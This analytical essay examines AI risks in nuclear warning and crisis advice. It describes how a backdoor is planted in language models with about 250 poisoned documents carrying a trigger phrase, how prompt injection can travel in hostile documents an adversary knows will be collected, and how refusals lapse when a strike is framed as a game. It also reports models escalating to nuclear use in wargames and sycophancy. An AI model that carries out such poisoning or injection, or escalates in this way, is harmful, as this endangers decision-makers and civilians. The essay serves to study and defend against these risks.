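Decoys are cruder than adversarial patterns and have been used in war for much longer. A good inflatable launcher fools both the classifier and the analyst who checks its output, whereas an adversarial pattern usually fools only the classifier. An analyst who opens the original image will see a lorry with an odd pattern on its roof. The easiest defence against such patterns is therefore to keep the original images within reach and give analysts a reason to look at them. Engineers can also add altered images to the training data,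 though this helps most against the kinds of alteration they anticipated. Tamburrini says no patch exists for attacks on inputs or training data, because both exploit weaknesses in the learning method itself.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning changes the model itself, because the model is trained on the attacker's false examples. The most worrying result is a backdoor, because ordinary tests won't reveal it unless they happen to include its trigger.

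Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that very large training sets protect models by diluting a few bad documents among billions of good ones. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (internal numbers), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The goal was to make the model produce nonsense after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

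The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was noticeably damaged when perplexity rose by 50, and the trigger raised it by more than 200.

For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model of that size, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. A government could perhaps plant that many, but one person could write 250.

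Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. They taught one model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning as the more widely studied point of attack and arguably the more accessible one. Fine-tuning probably also matters most for a military buyer, who is more likely to adapt a commercial model than to build one from scratch. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but say researchers know less about how practical this would be.

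These experiments are still far from a useful weapon. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that companies give models before release, and earlier findings on that question are inconclusive. In a separate test with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Nobody has published how many documents it would take to teach a model, for instance, to play down reports of one country's missile movements.

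The attacker also needs access twice, first to poison the data and then, perhaps years later, to get the trigger to the model at the right moment. Delivering the trigger would be easy if the model processes foreign news, since any government can put an odd phrase in a press release, but much harder if it processes only radar signals.

Buyers can filter training data, record where it came from, and retrain on data they trust. None of this gives them certainty, and uncertainty can do damage even without an attack. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, saw this in a tabletop exercise they ran as part of a project for the US State Department. The players, who included officials and AI researchers, acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. As the game went on, the countries added AI to more of their nuclear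 systems, first to merge data, then to support decisions and finally to help choose targets.

Players kept asking how they could know that nobody had poisoned their systems. They worried most when they had to depend on a single system that merged many sources. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but nobody was sure this was technically possible. They saw that such doubt could lead policymakers to distrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

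The exercise is also evidence against the third step in the usual story, in which leaders accept whatever the machine produces. The players had more confidence in human sources than in AI ones. This is only slightly reassuring, since the systems were imaginary and new to them. Wehsener and colleagues also think the results would have been very different without AI researchers in the room to ask the right questions. One technical expert suggested treating the output as an idea that still needs verification, which would help against nearly every attack in this section. A false lead then wastes an analyst's afternoon, which is far less dangerous than the same falsehood when everyone relies on the program for verification.

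### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection requires even less access than poisoning. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it has to read as one stream of text. Developers train it to obey the user and treat the documents only as information, but this training is not a guarantee, and the model may still follow an instruction hidden in a document. The attack doesn't change the model, which may handle the next document correctly, so the fault is hard to reproduce.

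An attacker therefore only has to write something that the model will later read. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed because so much of what they collect is written by their adversaries. A government that suspects a rival of intercepting its messages can add text meant for the rival's model, and the rival's own collection system will carry that text past its security measures. The model might then leave a warning out of its summary or make a doubtful claim sound settled. If the model is an agent with access to other tools, it might also send a message or change a file.

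Defences exist, but tests have often overstated how well they work. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues examined 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr's team designed new attacks for each defence and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Success against older attacks is therefore very weak evidence that a defence will stop an opponent who has studied it.

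In a larger test, a public competition that Andy Zou and colleagues reported on in July 2025, people made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 AI agents. A little over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3 percent. If each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of success, an attacker would probably fail with a single attempt but would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred.

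This difference matters for military systems because the competitors could see their results and try again, whereas a foreign intelligence service that plants a sentence in an intercepted message may never learn what happened to it. Models have also changed since 2025, and published success rates go out of date quickly. Still, there seems to be little reason to build an intelligence system on the assumption that its model will always ignore hostile text.

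Limiting the damage is more dependable. A model that reads foreign documents should not be able to send messages or alter records, and each claim in its summary should link to the original passage so that an analyst can check it. Links don't help when the model leaves out a passage, so someone also has to read a sample of the documents in full.

### Fake evidence for leaders

An attacker can also deceive people directly, rather than through the military's AI, by using deepfakes, which are recordings fabricated or altered with AI. To impersonate a leader this way, the attacker needs samples of the leader's face and voice, which public speeches supply, and a way to get the recording to an audience.

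The more realistic danger from deepfakes is that they change what one side believes about the other. A fake of the president couldn't launch a missile, since even a perfect copy of his voice wouldn't supply the codes. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate statements by political or military leaders during a crisis, or use language models to write disinformation that distorts warning indicators, public opinion and even internal military messages. Tamburrini adds that deterrence depends on credible threats, and that fakes could undermine it by making leaders look irrational or inconsistent. Tamburrini's worry seems weaker, because rival governments have much better ways to judge a president than viral videos.

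The most telling real case involved a crude piece of text, not a deepfake. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry pointed out that the story was false, and nothing came of it. But the story had fooled a senior minister of a nuclear state in peacetime, when he had plenty of time to check.

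Much more convincing fakes appeared during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. One video used AI to put false words over footage of a real press conference, so that Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people saw it, and several Indian news outlets reported it as true before fact-checkers exposed it. Nobody has shown that either government acted on the video, and the two air forces had their own ways of counting losses. It misled ordinary viewers, which could still matter if an angry or overconfident public makes it harder for leaders to stop fighting.

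India's chief of defence staff first acknowledged that India had lost aircraft on 31 May, three weeks after the ceasefire. So during the fighting, viewers could not use official admissions to tell a fake report of Pakistani losses from accurate reports of Indian ones.

Fakes also make real evidence less useful. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes are common, a liar can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Suppose that when missile launchers leave their base, a video of it appears 90 percent of the time. If a fake video appears in 1 percent of the cases in which they stay put, seeing a video multiplies the odds of a real departure by 90. If fakes appear in 30 percent of those cases, it multiplies the odds by only 3. A government secretly moving its launchers would benefit from this even if it had made no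 fakes itself.

Wehsener and colleagues also apply the phrase to military AI, where an attacker who poisons data may benefit simply because nobody can decide what to believe. This indecision could delay a reckless response to a false report or a necessary response to a true one.

Digital signatures can prove that a recording came from a particular device and that nobody has changed it since. They work well for official statements but less well for war footage, most of which comes from unknown people filming on phones. The simplest way to check an alarming statement attributed to a foreign leader is to call that leader's government. The government might lie, but if the statement is fake, it has a strong reason to convince the caller of that.

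### What stands in the attacker's way

Unlike public chatbots, many nuclear systems run on isolated networks with no internet connection, which keeps out most attackers but not the most skilled. Wehsener and colleagues point to Stuxnet, the malicious software that reached Iran's isolated uranium centrifuges in 2010, and to the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which attackers got in through a supplier. They recommend applying the cybersecurity rule of "assume breach", which means planning as if an intruder were already inside, even to nuclear systems.

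Isolating the network also does not protect against half of these attacks. The software needs satellite images, intercepted messages and foreign news from outside, and these can carry a hostile pattern or sentence into the network.

Secrecy is a better defence. An attacker needs to know the model, or have a substitute for it, to find an adversarial example. Attackers can build a substitute, and inputs that fool it also fool the real model surprisingly often. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that hostile text they had optimized on freely available language models also worked on several commercial models they couldn't inspect. A secret radar classifier, trained on data no outsider has seen, should be much harder to copy. The attacker also gets few chances to practise and may not find out whether an attempt worked.

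But secrecy also keeps out friendly researchers. Nobody has publicly demonstrated any of these attacks on a working nuclear warning system, and nobody outside government could have. The risk to those systems could therefore be much higher or much lower than the public experiments suggest. The experiments show that the usual methods of building AI produce weaknesses that ordinary testing doesn't find, but not whether a military developer has noticed those weaknesses and designed around them.

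Redundant sensors are the best protection for missile warning. To fake an attack, a deceiver would have to make infrared satellites and ground radars show the same missiles on the same paths at the right times, without being detected as a jammer or intruder. This would be extremely difficult unless a single AI model merged the feeds. Intelligence work has no equally firm rule that two independent sources must agree.

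### Who would want a false alarm

An enemy planning a strike has an obvious reason to make the other side miss it. A motive for causing a false alarm is harder to find, because a state that tricks its rival into seeing incoming missiles invites a nuclear attack on its own cities. Fear of that attack is probably a stronger safeguard than anything an engineer could add. A state might still risk a few small false alarms to teach the other side's crews to ignore a real one, but this would be very dangerous, since it would work only if the crews and their leaders reacted calmly every time.

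A third party might be less afraid. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two states that someone else provokes by deception. They mostly imagined a smaller nuclear power firing a missile that one superpower would blame on the other. James Johnson argues in a 2021 article on catalytic nuclear war that AI and cyber operations have made such a provocation easier, so that even a group without nuclear weapons might attempt it. Rendall and colleagues also mention third parties among those who could use advanced AI for large-scale deception and propaganda.

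A catalytic deception would still be very hard to carry out. The two states would have to be close to war already, and the deception would have to get past both sides' checks without revealing who was behind it. Both governments would benefit from exposing the fraud, unlike in an ordinary deception, where one side is trying to hide the truth from the other. A working hotline would therefore protect against this threat better than almost any improvement to the AI. It would fail if the two governments had stopped believing each other, or if they had only minutes to talk.

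The more likely danger is a deception with a smaller aim. A state might corrupt its rival's image classifier just to keep its own launchers hidden, and fear of nuclear war wouldn't stop it because it wouldn't expect to cause one. If the rival discovered the corruption during a crisis, it couldn't tell whether the other side was protecting itself or preparing to strike. Wehsener and colleagues warn that corrupted data could reduce confidence in nuclear command systems and add to the pressure on commanders to use their weapons before they lose them. Specialists call it inadvertent escalation when a deliberate act leads to escalation that the actor didn't intend.

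Sabotage might be no better if the rival never found out about it. Rendall and colleagues point out that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Both sides would then be confident, because only the attacker would know about the sabotage.

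## Language models as advisers in a crisis

A language model can mislead a leader even if nobody has tampered with it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that such models might one day summarise documents, predict an adversary's moves and recommend actions to people making strategic decisions. A staff officer would feed in the night's reports and get back a one-page summary, an estimate of what the adversary intends and a ranked list of options. This would be attractive in a crisis, when time is short, because a model can read in minutes what would take the officer all day.

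But each job builds on the one before it, so a mistake in the summary carries through to the options.

### One missing sentence

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are quarrelling over an island, and three of one state's missile submarines leave port within two days. The other state's military staff has sixty relevant reports. One is a typhoon warning, which may explain the departures, because the first state always sends its submarines to sea before a typhoon.

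Before the submarines sailed, analysts put the chance that the rival was preparing an attack at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In normal weather, three departures in two days would be 20 times as likely if an attack was coming as if it wasn't, which would raise the odds to 20 to 99. With a typhoon on the way, the submarines would leave in either case, so their departure shouldn't change the odds.

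A model that leaves out the bulletin therefore raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1 percent to 17 percent. The model might also write that the submarines left "without the usual notice to shipping", which sounds natural but appears in none of the sixty reports. If an unannounced departure is five times as likely before an attack as otherwise, the odds rise further to 100 to 99, or about 50 percent.

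| What the leader reads | Apparent chance of an attack | First option on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Three submarines left port ahead of a typhoon | 1% | Keep watching |
| Three submarines left port | about 17% | Put bombers on alert |
| Three submarines left port without the usual notice | about 50% | Raise the alert of all nuclear forces |

The options fit the summary in every row, so a leader who questioned them closely would find nothing wrong. The bomber alert would then appear in the rival's intelligence reports, and the rival's staff would not know that a missing weather bulletin had caused it.

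### The first experiments

In most public experiments, researchers describe a crisis, offer the model some actions and record which it picks, without asking it to write a summary. Commentators often treat three findings from this work as one: that models choose escalation, that they give different answers to the same situation, and that they agree with whoever is asking. The evidence is much stronger for some of these findings than for others.

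*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was prompted by a report that the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning. In the study, eight fictional nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times. All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps that the researchers couldn't predict. With some models, the nations built up arms against each other, and in rare cases this ended in nuclear use.

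No people played, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and had language models simulate the same teams. Models and experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Telling the models that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. This suggests that models may be poor at estimating what a particular foreign leader will do.

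### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated longer crises centred on nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional superpowers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each action had a score between -95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

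In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached a score of 450, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use (a limited strike on a military target). In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level move with a higher one to represent accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 actions.

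The 95 percent figure may include games without a nuclear explosion, because two of the actions above 450 are threats. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use, and accidents may have pushed other games past 450. His university's announcement, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, reports that models *threatened* nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, but in the paper at least one side made nuclear threats in every game.

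The scoring is a bigger problem. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. A side that backed down therefore lost territory unless its opponent backed down even further. The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. In one, each leader read that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." A model that strikes first after reading this may simply be acting on its briefing.

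Payne replies to a related complaint, that his Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He points out that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently with identical briefings. Claude escalated to high levels with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 mark in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight with one. This is a good answer to the claim that the setting explains everything, but it does much less to explain what all three models had in common. The scoring would encourage their refusal to concede. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario that came with it.

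League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result with a different game. Their two nuclear-armed states, also played by AI, had a border dispute but set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' character, but they ran each version only a few times and say this can't settle the question.

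Other simulations fall somewhere in between. In those that RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes, models sometimes used nuclear weapons but usually kept the strikes limited, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. (RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

Payne's games also tested whether models can estimate intentions. Depending on the model, between 51 and 66 percent of forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move. That margin is wide, since all eleven rungs between a diplomatic protest and all-out conventional war fit inside 100 points. Between 6 and 11 percent of forecasts were at least 200 points too low. Some of the worst misses came near a deadline, when opponents based their forecasts on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint. The models were also predicting other models, which may be easier or harder than predicting a person.

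### Restraint in a larger test

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts and gave each prompt to every model five times, which yielded about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or war, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

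Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either nuclear use or a nuclear threat ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Jensen and colleagues' 2 percent is a share of single answers, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 moves on average. If each move had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of such games would contain at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). So a model that rarely chooses a nuclear strike on any single question can still be dangerous over a long crisis. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the rules, the scenarios or the models.

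The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

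An earlier benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found nearly the opposite. It tested older models on general foreign policy, and they often gave more escalatory advice to the United States and the United Kingdom than to China and Russia. Both results could be right, since the questions and the models differ, but a buyer couldn't have used the earlier result to predict the later one.

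All the models in the nuclear benchmark came out before mid-2026. For newer models, there is little evidence beyond informal tests such as *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), published on a personal website. In one scenario, a leader can save 1,000 civilians by destroying an enemy missile battery, but the strike will kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians who would be killed were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, which are from the same company and generation. This is weak evidence about any nationality bias, but it is a fairly good reason not to judge one model by closely related ones.

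### Different answers to the same question

Language models can be less predictable than a consistently hawkish adviser. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini.

This is less serious than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give that answer five times in a row only about 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵). More worryingly, on 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent. A leader who got the nuclear answer wouldn't know that the same question, asked again, might have produced advice to stick to conventional forces.

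The researchers used a setting that lets the model vary its wording and choices, and they shuffled the options each time, though the order seems to have had only a small effect. A military buyer could reduce the variation, but this would make the answers more uniform without making them more reliable, and rewording the question could still change them. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a game between two fictional nations. Only one nation had nuclear weapons, launching them would win the game, and the other side couldn't retaliate. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

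A consistent model can still give dangerous advice. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Still, inconsistency is probably the easiest of these problems to work with. A staff could ask the same question twenty times in different words and show the leader all the answers. If half recommend a nuclear threat and half recommend patience, the leader learns that the model's advice is inconsistent. Repetition helps much less with the missing typhoon bulletin, because twenty sets of options based on the same faulty summary will all share its mistake.

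### Agreeing with the person who asks

An adviser is sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested on everyday tasks. Training on human ratings is probably part of the cause, because people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't. A general who types "confirm that they're preparing to attack" might get a confirmation even if it's wrong.

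None of the crisis experiments above directly tests whether this happens in military advice, so it is much less clear than the usual warnings suggest. The nuclear benchmark comes closest, with two added sentences stating that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. When the suggested response was a strategic strike, these sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

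But a threat to the state's survival is new information, which a good adviser should take into account. Sycophancy would mean changing the advice because of what the leader believes or wants when the facts haven't changed. Jensen and colleagues included a local official's opinion in every question about arms control and about whether to build nuclear weapons, so they had no answers to questions without an opinion for comparison.

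The missing test for sycophancy would be easy to run. Researchers could give a model the same set of reports three times, adding "the president is inclined to strike", "the president is inclined to wait" or nothing. If its recommendations shifted to match the president's inclination, the model would be sycophantic, and a leader who consulted it for a second opinion would get their own opinion back with better arguments.

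### What a game can show about real advice

The most common objection to all these experiments is that models may treat a nuclear strike as a move in a game, where nobody dies. There is some evidence that calling an exercise a game changes how models respond. When Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, Claude Sonnet in particular. All nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports a similar change in late-2026 models, some of which refused to mark targets in images until researchers called the exercise a video game.

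This could mean that games exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a real strike. But a refusal that depends on one word in the prompt is a weak safeguard, because armed forces routinely run exercises, and a staff officer may also get past the refusal by calling a question an exercise, truthfully or not.

Critics also blame the training texts. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to serious writing on strategy rather than the war fiction people often mention. The classic books on nuclear weapons are about threats and resolve, and far less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials mostly keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text learns the exaggeration. This explanation is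 plausible, but nobody has shown it by changing the training texts and measuring the result. It also doesn't easily explain why League and Dawson's models, which had presumably been trained on the same books, still found ways out.

Panda and Reddie's main objection is that games between models produce data about models and can't show how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are right, and this is a reason not to use such games to predict a real war. It is a much weaker objection to using them to decide whether a model should advise a leader, because the leader needs to know how the model behaves.

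The objection that no state is known to give a language model this role is also true, as far as anyone outside government can tell. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Scale AI, the technology company that built the nuclear benchmark with a Washington think tank, says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI shouldn't make them. Both reply that the models may still shape what decision-makers read. That use is getting closer. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that xAI has agreed to let the US military use its Grok model in classified systems. In September 2025, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to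 put AI into nuclear command.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sensibly argues that crisis games are useful for stress-testing a model that might influence decisions and can expose its failures, but can't prove it safe. A senseless nuclear strike in a game is a good reason to worry about the model, while a hundred calm games are weaker evidence that it is safe, because it might still escalate under a condition those games didn't include, such as a deadline. Matlin also warns that when a language model decides what happens after each move, it can escalate a crisis that the players were handling well. Rivera and colleagues used a model in this way, so it may have caused some of the escalation they saw.

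None of these experiments tested the system that a military staff would use. That system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say each one needs separate testing because it may behave differently from the model alone. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with, so their benchmark can't show whether a model is more or less hawkish than the officer it would assist.

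The most informative experiment would include human players. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for wargames designed as experiments on how decision-support AI could change a nuclear crisis. One version would give teams of officers the same sixty reports, including one fact that should calm them, such as a typhoon warning. Some teams would use a model and others would not. The researchers would then count how many teams in each group raised the alert. They would need the comparison because human staffs also miss weather bulletins.

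## Why a human check can fail

In the spring of 2026, a language model's mistake led to preparations for an armed operation, even though a person was supervising the model. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a model to write an intelligence report. The report misleadingly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's account depends on a single news organisation, and his title seems overblown because stopping one ship is a long way from war. But the case closely matches the indirect route that Shanahan described in 2025, in which a model's error reaches commanders as ordinary intelligence.

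Governments usually respond to this worry by promising that a human will decide. The major nuclear states support that principle but haven't agreed how to put it into practice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*. A human check adds safety only if the person would sometimes reach a different answer from the machine, and there are several reasons they might not.

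### Approval without judgment

The most obvious reason is lack of time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If the workload is the same, each person is now responsible for about a hundred times as much. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that the tools that lighten people's mental load also encourage them to let the tools judge for them.

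A reviewer also needs other information to check the output against. With the output alone, a reviewer can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is true. It helps to know how the system produced the output, because a reviewer who can't see that the label "missile launcher" rests on one blurred image has no particular reason to doubt it. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that badly applied automation could make early-warning systems more opaque to the people using them.

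Fear of blame can also discourage an officer from overriding a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which finds that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful failures to act. Overriding a machine looks like an action, while accepting its output looks like following procedure. An officer who wrongly overrides a warning is personally responsible for the decision, but one who wrongly accepts it shares the blame with the software, its maker and its buyer. Even Petrov, who was right, said he was reprimanded for not keeping his log.

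Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of false alarms when she judges independently, but accepts the machine's verdict without checking in 80 percent of cases. She then judges only the other 20 percent, so her catch rate falls to 18 percent (0.2 × 0.9), and 82 out of 100 false alarms get past her instead of 10.

Adding reviewers is a poor remedy. If each one accepts the verdict in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, it takes twelve to get back to a 90 percent catch rate (1 − 0.82¹² is about 0.91). If the same tight deadline makes them all accept the verdict in the same cases, they can't catch more than 20 percent, however many there are.

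The problem is also hard to see in the records. Suppose an image classifier gives 1,000 verdicts, ten of them wrong, and reviewers never override a correct one. A careful reviewer who overrides nine of the wrong verdicts agrees with the machine 99.1 percent of the time. A reviewer who mostly defers and overrides only two agrees 99.8 percent of the time. A commander looking at these rates would probably conclude that both were doing their jobs.

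### Experiments with AI advice

The 80 percent figure is invented, and experiments give more modest results. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from a "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was right.

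People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with middling knowledge and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is plausible, but the 16 percent figure comes from a fitted curve with few people near that end. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

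These percentages also aren't rates of automation bias, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The participants had good reason to take advice. They averaged 53 percent correct in practice rounds with two possible answers, so many of them were close to guessing.

A less noticed result may matter more for military buyers. People changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. People may therefore give unfinished software the benefit of the doubt when they wouldn't give it to a person still in training.

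Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The advice was wrong in about half of those trials. When it was wrong, the cadets switched to it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

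This is encouraging, and it is better evidence than surveys that ask officers how much they trust AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice against the public's 52 percent, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Military training may not have caused the gap, because the public took the test three years earlier, and the cadets knew more about AI and were mostly men.

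The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the "well-tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets were trusting a description, which in real life may come from the company selling the software.

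There are a few reasons to think that real crews would do worse:

- **The participants answered before they saw the advice.** Someone who has already committed to an answer has something to defend. Many military systems show the machine's verdict first.
- **The advice was wrong about half the time.** Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A warning system that has been right for years would give its crew very little practice in doubting it.
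- **The test couldn't measure missed warnings.** People with an automated aid may also stop looking for what the aid fails to report. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues found this in a simulated flight task, where people with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that people without one noticed.

Horowitz (2026) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that automation bias may decline as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That seems likely if they have seen the software fail, but years of watching it succeed could increase the bias.

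### The Patriot shootings

Trained crews have shot down aircraft from their own side after software misidentified them. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies approaching objects. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They add that the organisation's established practice was to use the automated settings by default.

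The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, shows how little time and information the battery's crew had. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they thought a missile was coming straight at them. The plane didn't answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

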